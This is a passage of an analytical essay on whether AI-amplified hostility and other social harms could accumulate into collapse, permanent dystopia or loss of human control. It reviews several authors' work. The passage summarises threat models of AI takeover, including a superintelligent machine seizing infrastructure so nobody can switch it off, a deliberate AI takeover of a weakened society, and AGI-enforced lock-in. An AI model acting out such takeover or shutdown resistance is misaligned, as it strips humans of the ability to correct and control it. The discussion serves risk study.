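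The slave trade also damaged political and legal institutions, which could give people good reasons to be distrustful today. To separate this from inherited attitudes, the researchers compared the history of each person's ethnic group with that of the place where the person now lived. Both mattered, but the ethnic group's history mattered at least twice as much. People seem to take inherited distrust with them when they move, so repairing institutions might not be enough to remove it.

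The effect is real but small. By the researchers' figures, the slave trade explains only about 1 per cent of the variation in how much people trust their neighbours. Personal circumstances, national conditions and other influences account for far more.

Nunn and Wantchekon leave open whether the distrust is permanent. In some societies, distrust and weak institutions may keep reinforcing each other, or the effect may be fading slowly. They cite research estimating that the differences in political attitudes created by Germany's 45 years of division would take 20 to 40 years to disappear. If distrust faded at a similar rate relative to the length of its cause, the effects of four centuries of slave trading would take roughly 180 to 360 years to disappear. This comparison is very rough, but it shows why finding distrust after one century doesn't tell us whether it will last forever.

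### Why recovery and persistence can coexist

A country can become much less hostile and still keep traces of its old conflicts. V-Dem's experts rate how people treat their political opponents in a particular year, whereas the studies of German towns and African ethnic groups test for differences left by an earlier event. A grievance may have little effect for decades until an economic crisis or an ambitious politician revives it, which could help explain why so many countries relapse.

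The studies of persistence also do not show how common it is, because researchers have more reason to investigate an atrocity that might still matter than a quarrel that everybody has forgotten. Voigtländer and Voth found that hatred can last for centuries in some places, but they also point out that attitudes can change quickly, as attitudes towards homosexuality and working women have since the 1960s.

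Effects this persistent meet one of the tests for irreversible damage, because they remained after their original cause had gone. They do not meet the tests of scale or duration. Some German towns lost their inherited antisemitism while others kept it, and the slave trade was only one of many influences on trust. Six hundred years is also a tiny part of the future humanity might have, though it is a very long time for the people who suffer the consequences.

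Past recoveries do not guarantee future ones, however. Countries have usually recovered while others were less divided, and some had a lot of outside help. The Carnegie list attributes only three recoveries to foreign intervention. But it classes those of Belgium and Norway in 1945 as changes of regime, even though Allied victory had ended the German occupation of both. Polarisation rose in every region except Oceania between 2005 and 2020, so such help may become scarcer.

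### If AI kept supplying the cause

Many of the recoveries since 1900 began after a war, a dictatorship or an occupation had ended. AI systems could keep promoting or producing hostility for much longer than these lasted, because they can run continuously and cost little to run. They could also weaken some of the processes that helped old hatreds fade. Newcomers brought different attitudes to a growing German town, for example, but people who join a platform that promotes hostile posts see those posts too. Young people on the platform can also learn about old grievances from strangers, even if their parents never mention them.

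But hostility that lasts only because AI keeps provoking it may be easier to reverse than hostility that lasts by itself. A platform's owner can change its ranking system for everyone, whereas no medieval council could change what thousands of parents taught their children. The experiment on X suggests that changing the system might not be enough, since people may keep following the accounts that the old one led them to. Machine-written abuse would be harder still to stop if many groups were producing it with their own models.

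The historical record contains very little evidence about recovery under these conditions. Only three of the 105 recoveries, those in Egypt, Fiji and Senegal, began in 2012 or later, and the first two took place under authoritarian rule. The data end in 2020, before language models were widely used, and the five-year requirement excludes any recovery that began after 2016. The United States may be a better test. It was still severely polarised when the data ended, and a quarter of American adults say social media is their main source of news.

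## Whether social harms can accumulate into collapse

Besides hostility, AI contributes to social harms such as surveillance, disinformation and job losses. A society that could recover from any one of them might not survive them all at once, and some philosophers argue that such a combination could lead to an existential catastrophe. Hostility plays only a small part in their arguments. They explain fairly well how harms might combine, but less well why the damage would be permanent.

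### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh sets out two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive hypothesis, abrupt, large-scale events kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In the accumulative one, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken "systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

Kasirzadeh's main example of a decisive catastrophe is Bostrom's imaginary machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. Because the machine is far more intelligent than people, it can seize the world's computers, factories and energy supplies, and nobody can switch it off. She compares the accumulative hypothesis, which doesn't require such a machine, to climate change, in which each emission seems trivial but the total may do irreversible damage. The two hypotheses differ in where the trouble starts, how it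 spreads and what course it takes.

| | Decisive hypothesis | Accumulative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| Spread | Quickly reaches almost every part of society | Moves through particular groups of connected institutions |
| Course | Accelerates in one direction, with nothing to check it | Builds up over time, with temporary recoveries, until a trigger causes collapse |

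The collapse may be sudden under either hypothesis. Kasirzadeh compares it to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure. In the accumulative case, resilience declines gradually before the collapse.

Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses the distinction to criticise a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. They describe several "survival stories", ways humanity might avoid being destroyed by AI. In one, technical limits prevent anyone from building a sufficiently powerful system. Vredenburgh points out that even if such limits prevented a machine takeover, they would not remove accumulative risk, because governments and companies could still make society fragile by using weaker AI everywhere without proper safeguards.

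### A perfect storm in 2040

To illustrate her hypothesis, Kasirzadeh imagines the world of 2040, when AI manages much of daily life and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. Five kinds of harm have been building up, and she names the scenario "the perfect storm MISTER" after their initials:

- Manipulation. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
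- Insecurity. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and people struggle to tell real documents and messages from fakes.
- Surveillance and lost trust. Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves because someone might be watching.
- Economic destabilisation. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one.
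- Rights infringement. Constant monitoring has eroded privacy and free expression, and automated profiling leads to unjust treatment.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets collapse and riots break out. Years of propaganda have left people too divided to restore order together. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail as well. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh describes irreversible collapse at this point as a real possibility, not a certainty.

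Kasirzadeh counts hate speech among AI's social risks, but it is not one of the scenario's five named elements. She says that not all social risks have existential implications, and that the scenario focuses on those that could significantly affect the whole system. Hostility still plays a part, because propagandists exploit group identities and existing prejudices before the attack, and the resulting divisions hinder recovery. But hostility does not cause the power grid blackouts, and the scenario would still make sense if people distrusted official information without hating one another.

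### Bales's polycrisis

A similar argument comes from Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales assumes that, at least to begin with, no single government or company dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to keep up with, and nobody builds an AI with limitless ambitions like the paperclip maker's. He then makes three claims:

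- Harms. AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. His examples are cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment or lower wages, and the concentration of wealth and power.
- Interaction. These harms will do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone.
- Catastrophe. The combined damage will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, or to be one.

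Bales supports the claim about interaction by arguing that some harms could weaken a society's ability to deal with any problem, in four ways. Rising inequality could undermine the social contract, as people who cannot join the elite try to overthrow that elite and the unrest weakens the state. Repeated emergencies could exhaust the institutions that respond to them, just as Covid left Britain's health service with little spare capacity. Wealthy people might do little about the harms because private hospitals and gated communities protect them from the worst effects. Disinformation could leave people unable to agree on what is wrong or what to do about it.

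Bales then describes three routes from a polycrisis to an existential catastrophe. In the first, a few people, companies or states use AI to gain extreme power and keep it. In the second, competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until humans no longer control society, a process close to what other researchers call gradual disempowerment. The third is a deliberate takeover by AI. He thinks this would be easier in a society that had already given AI a lot of power and was too disorganised to resist, so the AI would not need to be as capable or ambitious as it would in a healthy society.

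Bales wants to show only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and says he has not shown that it is more likely than not. He compares his approach to how NASA plans a space mission, looking for possible serious failures without having to prove that any will happen. He also deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI might help. For example, AI might improve defences against hackers more than it helps the hackers, and a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms. Leaving these out makes sense when exploring a worst case, but an estimate of the actual risk would have to include them, and Bales acknowledges that a full evaluation of his model would too.

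Hostility is not on Bales's list of harms either. He comes closest when he mentions polarisation as a possible effect of disinformation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which adopts Kasirzadeh's distinction, divides accumulative risks into erosion of knowledge, concentration of power, mass unemployment, lock-in of values, and human dependence on machines. Hostility might contribute to some of these, but it does not have its own category.

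### The argument as five premises

Put in general terms, the argument for accumulation into collapse has five premises:

1. AI causes several kinds of serious harm in the same period.
2. The harms reinforce one another.
3. They wear down resilience faster than people repair it.
4. A shock then causes a global collapse.
5. Humanity never recovers.

Kasirzadeh's argument depends on all five. Bales's depends on something like the first three, but his routes to catastrophe mostly end in a lasting bad order or an AI takeover rather than a collapse. An objection to the idea of permanent collapse therefore weakens Kasirzadeh's argument much more than Bales's.

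### Harms that feed one another

AI can almost certainly cause several kinds of harm at once. Bales wrote in February 2025 that language models' hacking skills were still rudimentary, but that is no longer true. The evidence that AI causes hostility is weaker, since experiments have found that ranking algorithms only slightly affect how people feel about their opponents.

Harms could also reinforce one another. Bales suggests that disinformation might damage the economy, that the resulting unemployment might alienate people, and that alienated people might be more susceptible to disinformation. But such a loop does not necessarily grow without limit. Suppose each cycle adds half as much harm as the one before. The total is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., which never exceeds twice the original harm. If each cycle adds nine-tenths as much, the total approaches ten times the original. In this model, the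 total grows without limit only if each cycle adds at least as much harm as the last. Bales similarly says that loops are especially worrying if they lose strength slowly or not at all.

The outcome depends on how strong the feedback loop is, and nobody has measured this for hostility. Li and colleagues draw on research into "reinforcing spirals", in which people choose media that suit their views and the media then shape those views. Other experiences can weaken such a spiral, and it does not always escalate. For example, someone who sees angry posts all evening may spend the next day working happily with people from the other party.

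### Damage and repair

Harms that reinforce one another could still leave a society in good health if people repaired the damage quickly enough. A simple model with invented numbers shows what this depends on. Let R be a society's resilience on a scale from 0 to 100, and let d be the number of points that AI-related harms remove each year. The change in resilience over a year is

0.1 × R × (1 − R/100) − d

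The first part of the formula represents repair, which is fastest at R = 50, where it restores 2.5 points a year. Repair is slow when R is near 100 because there is little to fix, and when R is near zero because the people and institutions that would do the fixing are struggling themselves.

| Damage per year, d | Level at which resilience settles | Sudden loss needed to cause collapse |
|---|---|---|
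| 1 | 89 | 77 |
| 2 | 72 | 45 |
| 2.4 | 60 | 20 |
| 2.6 | It never settles | None |

As the damage increases, a smaller shock is enough to start a decline that people cannot stop. This is essentially the accumulative hypothesis. If the damage exceeds 2.5 points a year, society collapses even without a shock, although this may take a long time. A society that starts at 100 and loses 2.6 points a year reaches zero after about 275 years.

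The result depends on the assumption that harm weakens repair. If people instead repaired a tenth of the missing resilience every year, however bad things were, a society losing 2.6 points a year would settle at 74 and recover from any shock. Kasirzadeh and Bales both think that accumulated harm would make a society less able to correct itself, and Bales proposes four mechanisms to explain how. Whether they are right is probably the most important question about the accumulative hypothesis, apart from whether a collapse would be permanent.

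People may also fail to notice that resilience is falling. Vredenburgh gives the example of the financial system, where decades of deregulation led banks to hold less and less cash. Banks that ran short could borrow from others, so individual problems did not lead to stricter rules, and the system looked sound until reserves were too low to withstand a shock. Similarly, in the model, societies losing 2 and 2.6 points a year would be hard to tell apart at first. After ten years their resilience would be 87 and 83, though the first is heading for a stable level and the second for zero.

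Vredenburgh concludes that accidents may not give enough warning of accumulative risk. Caution may also fail because each new use of AI adds little danger. A government that considers one system at a time may reasonably approve every one, even if it would have rejected the whole set. The same could happen with many small changes that each make a platform slightly more hostile.

AI may also reduce resilience without harming anyone at first. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, points out that resilience often depends on diversity and spare capacity, which can look wasteful if the goal is short-term efficiency. Farmers who all rely on one AI-recommended technique may do well until it fails. Their shared reliance would be a serious weakness in the food supply that is unrelated to hostility.

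Research on past societies gives hostility at most an indirect role in collapse. *The people's history of collapse*, a review of that research, finds that inequality makes societies fragile and democratic participation makes them more resilient. Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* also finds that more democratic societies tend to be more resilient. These findings support Bales's worry about the social contract. They also imply that hostility would matter if it drove large numbers of people out of politics, but not that hostility causes collapse directly.

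### The missing resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios like Kasirzadeh's leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He says that her feedback loops only make things worse and that the people in her scenario are passive while society falls apart. Historically, disruptive technologies have provoked organised resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and more recently American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules to protect them from AI.

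Jedlička also doubts that AI will affect every country in the same way. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and a stronger tradition of protecting workers, so it may cope better with job losses. China's government has tighter control over how companies use AI. If resilience fell in some countries but not others, those that stayed resilient could help the rest. Warnings can also prevent what they predict. Fear of advanced AI might become strong enough to change how people develop it before the feared systems exist, a possibility Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

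Jedlička's criticism of Kasirzadeh is slightly overstated. Her diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries, and she mentions corrective feedback in a note about when it might fail. She also expects citizens to resist surveillance, but in her account governments respond with more surveillance and the resistance never succeeds. Jedlička is right that this failure needs an explanation, since resistance has sometimes won protective rules or changed the law.

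But resistance would not necessarily repair the harm. Jedlička expects AI to cause serious conflict, possibly between "AI-loyalists" who depend on the industry and "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or freedom to it, and accepts that it could become violent. He adds that polarisation might pass a threshold and start to reinforce itself. He also warns against survivorship bias, because societies have often corrected themselves in the past but may not be as lucky with machines more intelligent than people. His argument gives a reason to think a smooth slide into collapse is less likely, but it doesn't show that things would end well.

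Hostility may slow repair, because people who hate one another may be unable to unite against a common threat. But the movements that Jedlička describes were angry, and some of that anger may have been necessary. A government that suppressed all hostile speech might also silence people who were trying to draw attention to a real problem.

### Whether anyone could test the hypothesis

Another objection, which Kasirzadeh raises herself, is that nobody could track so many small disruptions or predict their combined effect. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how the world works. She wants computer simulations of how harms combine, and monitoring systems that follow disruptions across society and warn when those disruptions approach dangerous thresholds.

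These are good reasons to collect more data, but a realistic hypothesis must still be possible to disprove. Currently, almost any observation would fit the hypothesis that social harms can accumulate into collapse. Its supporters could say that a country's recovery from a crisis may be temporary, or that resilience may be falling unnoticed during years when nothing goes wrong.

Li and colleagues give three reasons why accumulative harms are hard to detect. There may be no striking event, other causes are usually involved, and researchers have to decide what to measure and for how long. If someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, for example, the chatbot may have caused the isolation, or the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated. As Li and colleagues say, these difficulties are not evidence that the risk is absent, but they are not evidence that it is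 present either.

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) criticizes most accounts of AI catastrophe for lacking concrete steps from current systems to disaster, and maps such steps for six types of risk. A similar map for hostility would have to show which institutions fail, in what order, and how hostility damages each one. Kasirzadeh's scenario has a clear sequence of events after the cyberattack but is much vaguer about how the five harms weaken society beforehand.

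Vredenburgh suggests learning from central banks, which use stress tests to see whether banks could survive a sudden shock. Researchers could test whole societies in a similar way by comparing how long they take to restore electricity, reopen schools or agree on emergency spending after comparable disasters. If resilience is declining, recoveries should be getting slower. In the model, a society that loses 2.4 points a year recovers from a small shock almost four times as slowly as one that loses 1 point. If researchers found no slowing over several decades, that would be fairly strong evidence against the hypothesis. They could also check whether more hostile countries recover more slowly than less hostile ones with similar wealth and institutions.

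### From a shock to a global collapse

In *Theories and Models*, Roman reports that the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established level of social and political complexity. Many societies have collapsed in this sense, but the accumulative hypothesis requires the whole world to do so at roughly the same time, which has never happened.

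Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could be enough to cause collapse once society had become fragile. But the trigger in her scenario is an attack that blacks out parts of three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy world. Accumulated harm matters only if a healthier world would survive the same attack. In the model, a sudden loss of 50 points destroys societies that were losing 2 or 2.4 points a year, but not one that was losing 1. A sudden loss of 80 points destroys all three, so in that case the shock is the main cause.

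Bales acknowledges this problem and says one could strengthen his claim about catastrophe by requiring that the catastrophe would not happen without the interactions between harms. He keeps the weaker version but focuses on cases where the interactions make catastrophe much worse or more likely.

Close connections between countries make a global collapse more plausible than it was in the past. Kasirzadeh's example is the Covid pandemic, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Chin cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that small failures in complex, tightly connected systems can interact in unexpected ways and cause enormous accidents, even when every part works as intended. However, the pandemic did not cause a global collapse, and the connections that spread the disruption also carried vaccines and money. The 2008 financial crisis also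 spread around the world, and governments contained it.

Hostility could make containment harder, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but only if it interfered with something essential. Engineers restoring a power grid need spare parts, fuel and physical safety, and they can work even if the public is bitterly divided. Hostility would matter much more if armed groups attacked repair crews or governments refused to share equipment with countries they blamed for the attack. Both are possible, but they go well beyond online insults and threats.

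### Whether people could rebuild

The final premise is that humanity never recovers. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed many times without causing human extinction or permanent ruin. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, so a failure in one region or sector can quickly become global. This is a good reason to think a collapse could spread further than before, but it does not explain why people would be unable to rebuild afterwards.

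Kemp also thinks a modern collapse would be worse than earlier ones. According to an article in the Burlington Gazette, he said that past collapses were regional and often benefited ordinary people, who escaped taxation and domination and went back to farming. After the fall of Rome, he said, people became taller and healthier. He expects a collapse today to be global and disastrous for everyone. His publisher's description of *Goliath's Curse* says it would likely be long-lasting, which does not necessarily mean permanent.

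There are many historical examples of recovery, but none from a global collapse. The video channel A Happier World collected several in its summary of a chapter by William MacAskill. Europe's population took about two centuries to recover from the Black Death. Hiroshima regained its earlier population within a decade of the atomic bombing in 1945. Rome's population took about 1,400 years to surpass its ancient peak. All these places could eventually draw on people, goods or ideas from elsewhere. No collapse on record has killed more than a fifth of the world's population.

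Recovery time also depends on how complex a society was, how much it lost and what level it is supposed to regain, as *How long until recovery after collapse?* points out. Survivors might restore farming within a few years but need centuries to make computer chips again.

In a draft written in 2019 and 2020, the researcher Rodriguez estimated how long recovery would take if people had lost both industry and agriculture. Humans took up to about 300,000 years to develop a technological society the first time. She expected survivors to be between 3 and 90 times faster because they would still have books, tools, machines to take apart and some of the old knowledge. Her best guess was 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess was 1,000 to 33,000 years.

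To estimate the chance of recovery, Rodriguez assumed that only a natural disaster that wiped out humanity could prevent it, and put the odds of such a disaster at 1 in 870,000 a year. The chance of recovery would then be about 99.99 per cent if it took 100 years, and about 96 per cent if it took 33,000 years, which is just below the lower end of her published range of 97 to 99.99 per cent.

These percentages are far less certain than they look. They leave out the possibility that survivors destroy themselves, or that a rebuilt civilisation collapses again for the same reasons as the first. Agriculture began independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that people would rediscover it, but the Industrial Revolution happened only once and may have depended on unusual luck. Survivors might also have trouble finding easily mined coal. Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are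 probably substantially wrong. She has since come to think that permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

Even so, her concerns are mostly about climate, resources and knowledge, and hostility would not remove any of these. A 33,000-year recovery would also take up only about 3 per cent of a million-year future, so the delay alone would not be an existential catastrophe. The loss would be large enough only if people never recovered, or if what they rebuilt was much worse.

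For hostility, permanence is the weakest of the five premises. To prevent recovery, hatred would have to stop every group of survivors from rebuilding, generation after generation. *Population After a Catastrophe* cites earlier work by Rodriguez which found that even if more than 90 per cent of people died, it was unlikely that every viable group of survivors would die out in the following decades. The groups would probably be scattered, and some might rarely meet the people they had learned to hate. They would not all have to cooperate, either. The Industrial Revolution started in one country and spread, so one reasonably peaceful society might be enough to start another industrial revolution.

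A collapse would also remove much of AI's influence on hostility. The platforms, automated accounts and language models that spread abuse all need electricity, data centres and working networks, and in Kasirzadeh's scenario the power grid fails first. Hatreds could outlast the technology that had encouraged them, as medieval hatreds outlasted the plague in some German towns, but those hatreds did not stop Germany from industrialising.

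Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but cannot rule it out. In a comment on A Happier World's summary, he suggested that it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse for future progress than today's. Hostility seems more likely to do lasting damage by shaping those systems than by preventing recovery. For example, survivors who blamed a neighbouring people for the disaster might rebuild their power stations within a few centuries and still teach their children to hate that people.

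## Whether a damaged society could last without collapsing

A society could lose most of the value of its future without collapsing. Power stations, farms and hospitals might keep working forever in a world where very little worth having ever happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats biological survival, civilisational capacity and meaningful agency as separate aspects of a future, so people could keep the first two and permanently lose the third. Anyone who thinks hostility could cause this kind of catastrophe needs to explain why people with working institutions would never improve a society that made them miserable, rather than why survivors would fail to rebuild.

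### Ord's three kinds of dystopia

Ord calls this outcome an "unrecoverable dystopia", a civilisation that survives but is stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value". It is one of his three main types of existential catastrophe, along with extinction and unrecoverable collapse. He divides it further by how many of the people living in it want it:

- Enforced. Some people want the dystopia and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. North Korea is arguably a local example.
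- Undesired. Nobody wants it, but everyone has a reason to keep doing what sustains it. Fishing crews that each catch as much as they can may empty a sea they all depend on.
- Desired. Most people want it, although it lacks most of what would make a future valuable. They might, for example, hand everything over to machines that turn out to have no feelings.

A permanently hostile, distrustful society would probably be an undesired dystopia. Suppose two parties each choose whether to campaign politely or viciously. If both are polite, each gains 3 points, and if both are vicious, each gains 1. If only one is vicious, it gains 4 and its rival gets nothing. Whatever its rival does, a party gains 1 more point by being vicious, so each ends up with 1 point instead of 3.

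A well-known way out of this trap is for the parties to agree to a rule that takes more than 1 point from offenders, so that each party would do better by being polite. The trap could last forever only if something always prevented such agreements or always made them fail.

Someone powerful could also enforce hostility if they benefited from keeping people divided. It is harder to imagine most people wanting hostility, but each camp might prefer another century of conflict to a compromise with people it despised. Even then, the society might not be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. People who hate their political opponents still fall in love, raise children and cure diseases, so their lives have far more than "little or no value".

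### What could hold a society in place

In the past, even the most determined rulers died, and their successors often wanted something else. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this and other causes of change. He draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, in which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, could preserve an institution indefinitely. In MacAskill's version, a government that dominates the world takes four steps:

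1. It writes a constitution and builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce it.
2. It gives the AGI power over the machines that do police and military work, including the power to stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that the working systems still have the same goal.

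MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the U.S. Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify that the other's machines would obey it. A constitution enforced this way could say almost anything, so it could include laws that kept hostile groups apart forever. But the plan requires an AGI that reliably does what its makers intended. If they got its goal wrong, they might lose control of it or preserve something that nobody had chosen.

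Other technologies could more directly stop people's attitudes from changing. Rulers might live indefinitely, or people might design their descendants to share their values. MacAskill also imagines political extremists altering their own minds so that they could never lose their loyalty to their party. If enough people on both sides did this, hostility itself could become permanent. There are few other ways that could happen, and this one depends on a technology that does not exist.

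A regime would not need all these tools at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government secure for ten years uses that time to become secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. If a regime had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, and every period lasted ten years, its chance of surviving for a thousand years would be about 1 in 38,000. If each period were instead twice as long as the last, it would have about a 17 per cent chance of surviving 17 periods, which would total 1.3 million years.

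MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks it likely enough to deserve a lot of attention. Holden Karnofsky, who has also argued that this century could determine the very long-term future, was more cautious. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

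Most of these mechanisms also need someone who wants to preserve a particular order, so they explain an enforced dystopia much better than an undesired one, which everybody would like to leave. One exception is defence-dominance, where defending territory is much easier than conquering it. If this became permanent, hostile states might face one another without any of them ever winning. But their citizens could still live well, as many people did during the Cold War.

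### Ruined reasoning as a point of no return

People could lose their chance to prevent a catastrophe long before it happens. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people who want to prevent an AI takeover should worry most about the point of no return, when they can no longer do much to reduce the risk. That point might come years before any AI has political control.

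One of his three examples involves persuasion tools, AI that helps people change other people's minds. In it, AI is not yet very capable at anything except persuasion, but politics has become so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI companies to take the danger seriously. The factions with the most money and data have the best tools, so their preferred topics dominate public attention. When someone later builds a more dangerous AI, no one can organise a response.

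In Kokotajlo's example, hostility contributes to the loss of humanity's future without society collapsing first. But the takeover destroys that future, and tribal politics only prevents people from stopping it. If AI turned out to be easy to control, the same politics might do no permanent damage. The example therefore supports the claim that hostility could help cause a catastrophe, but not that a hostile society would itself be one.

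It is also unclear how much persuasion tools would damage public reasoning. People can use them to spread the truth. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Ord argues that truth does more to help an idea spread when a culture encourages rigorous debate. Much may therefore depend on whether courts, laboratories and newspapers still reward people for being right. Kokotajlo says that influence over the future might disappear gradually and that the loss may already have begun, so there may be no single date to watch for.

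### How people could lose control of their culture

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe in which people and organisations hand over more and more work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, until humans can no longer meaningfully influence the economy, governments or culture. This could happen without a dictator or an AI that plans to seize power. Of the three areas, culture is the closest to online hostility, since it includes beliefs, values, customs, art and media.

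The argument starts from the idea that beliefs and customs compete to spread, a little like living things. Until now, they have all needed human hosts. Useful ones, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes, often spread because they helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ones could spread too, but those that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when it lost out to others. This has given people some, though far from complete, protection against the most destructive ideas.

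AI could weaken that protection because it may eventually create, choose, spread and respond to ideas without people, whereas a printing press needs people to write and read the books. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to welcome much of this. AI companions can offer unlimited patience and affection, and AI can produce stories and songs cheaply and tailor them to each person. As more of social life comes to depend on AI, avoiding it will also become harder.

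Ideas would then spread partly because AI systems could easily interpret and reproduce them. An early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and some of this text became training data for later models. The harm was small, but a few lines of prompting could make even another company's model behave like Sydney.

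AI could also speed up cultural change by testing huge numbers of messages and finding more divisive political stories or more convincing conspiracy theories before people had learned to resist them. Hostility is one of several harmful things that AI might make more contagious in this way.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes but has little influence. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is thriving although their cultures are marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer understand the culture around them or benefit from it. AI systems might sustain an ideology disastrous for humans, because the ideology could survive without human supporters.

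### Why people might not regain control

People can often reverse a bad cultural change through protests, elections, strikes or new laws. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these remedies work largely because governments and companies need people. Governments need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and even a dictatorship needs human guards, who might refuse an order. If AI produced most of the wealth and ran the police and army, a government could ignore its citizens at much less risk. It might also be able to predict protests and stop them before they threatened it.

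Using one part of society to repair another could make matters worse. If a government paid an income to everyone who had lost work to AI, they would depend on a government that no longer relied on their taxes. If the government regulated culture to protect people from manipulation, it would gain more power over what they believed. Companies that profited from replacing workers with AI could spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising to protect their position.

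Jedlička, who criticises Kasirzadeh for underestimating organised resistance, also criticises this scenario. But the argument about dependence is at least a partial answer. American screenwriters could win concessions by striking because the studios needed scripts, whereas a strike by people whose work nobody needs would achieve very little. It is harder to say how much influence people would keep through votes, property and law. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely permanent disempowerment is. They think intervention is still possible, although they know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

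Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, gives another reason why people might not recover. Someone who loses a job knows it, but culture shapes what people want, so they may not recognise a change in their own values as a loss. The concern is serious but hard to test, because people could be content in either a healthy culture or a captured one. Sahoo proposes an index to track how much of culture people still create and select, how much they interact with one another instead of with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is. Sahoo also says that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics, a much stronger claim than most experiments on feeds support.

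### Hostile but still in control

Hostility and disempowerment can each exist without the other. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. Voters who hate one another may still be able to replace their government, change its policies and switch off a machine. People might also be kind to one another and happy with their AI companions after losing all influence over how their society works. They would be less likely to complain about that loss, whereas complaints about online hostility are common.

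Disagreement may even protect human control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* attributes humanity's resilience to its many different parts, which do not all fail in the same way. If one country handed its government over to AI, rivals that distrusted the idea might keep human officials and avoid the same mistake. But the rivals might also adopt AI faster for fear of falling behind, so distrust between countries could either slow disempowerment or speed it up.

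Hostility could also lead people to give up control. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI systems amplify selected causes of outrage, making human debate look slow and inefficient. Institutions then delegate more decisions to AI, people get out of practice at making them, and eventually nobody can challenge the AI's decisions. The first step is easy to imagine, since voters tired of a deadlocked parliament might welcome an AI that got things done, but they could also respond by changing the voting system or electing someone else.

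*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses real conversations to examine how people can let a chatbot distort their judgement. It distinguishes this problem from the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is more permanent and affects whole institutions. For example, someone who lets a chatbot write an angry message to a relative has lost some control over that message, but not over the government.

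### Three imagined worlds

Three invented cases can help to test whether a damaged society would be an existential catastrophe in its own right.

In the first scenario, every democracy goes through a century of bitter politics before the hatred fades. If this halved the value of those hundred years, humanity would lose 0.005 per cent of the value of a million-year future, far too little to count as an existential catastrophe.

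The loss could be much larger if people made permanent decisions during that century, such as who would own the resources of space. If bitter politics added ten percentage points to the chance of a decision that destroyed half of the future's value, the expected loss would be 5 per cent, a thousand times the direct damage. This is still well below the 50 per cent threshold, and the catastrophe would be the bad decision, with hostility as one of its causes.

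In the second world, faked evidence is so common that people trust only those they know personally, and no large group can agree on facts. Such a society can hardly run an election or a vaccination programme, let alone a big scientific project. If this lasted for ever, it might be what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, and the loss could be large enough to count as existential.

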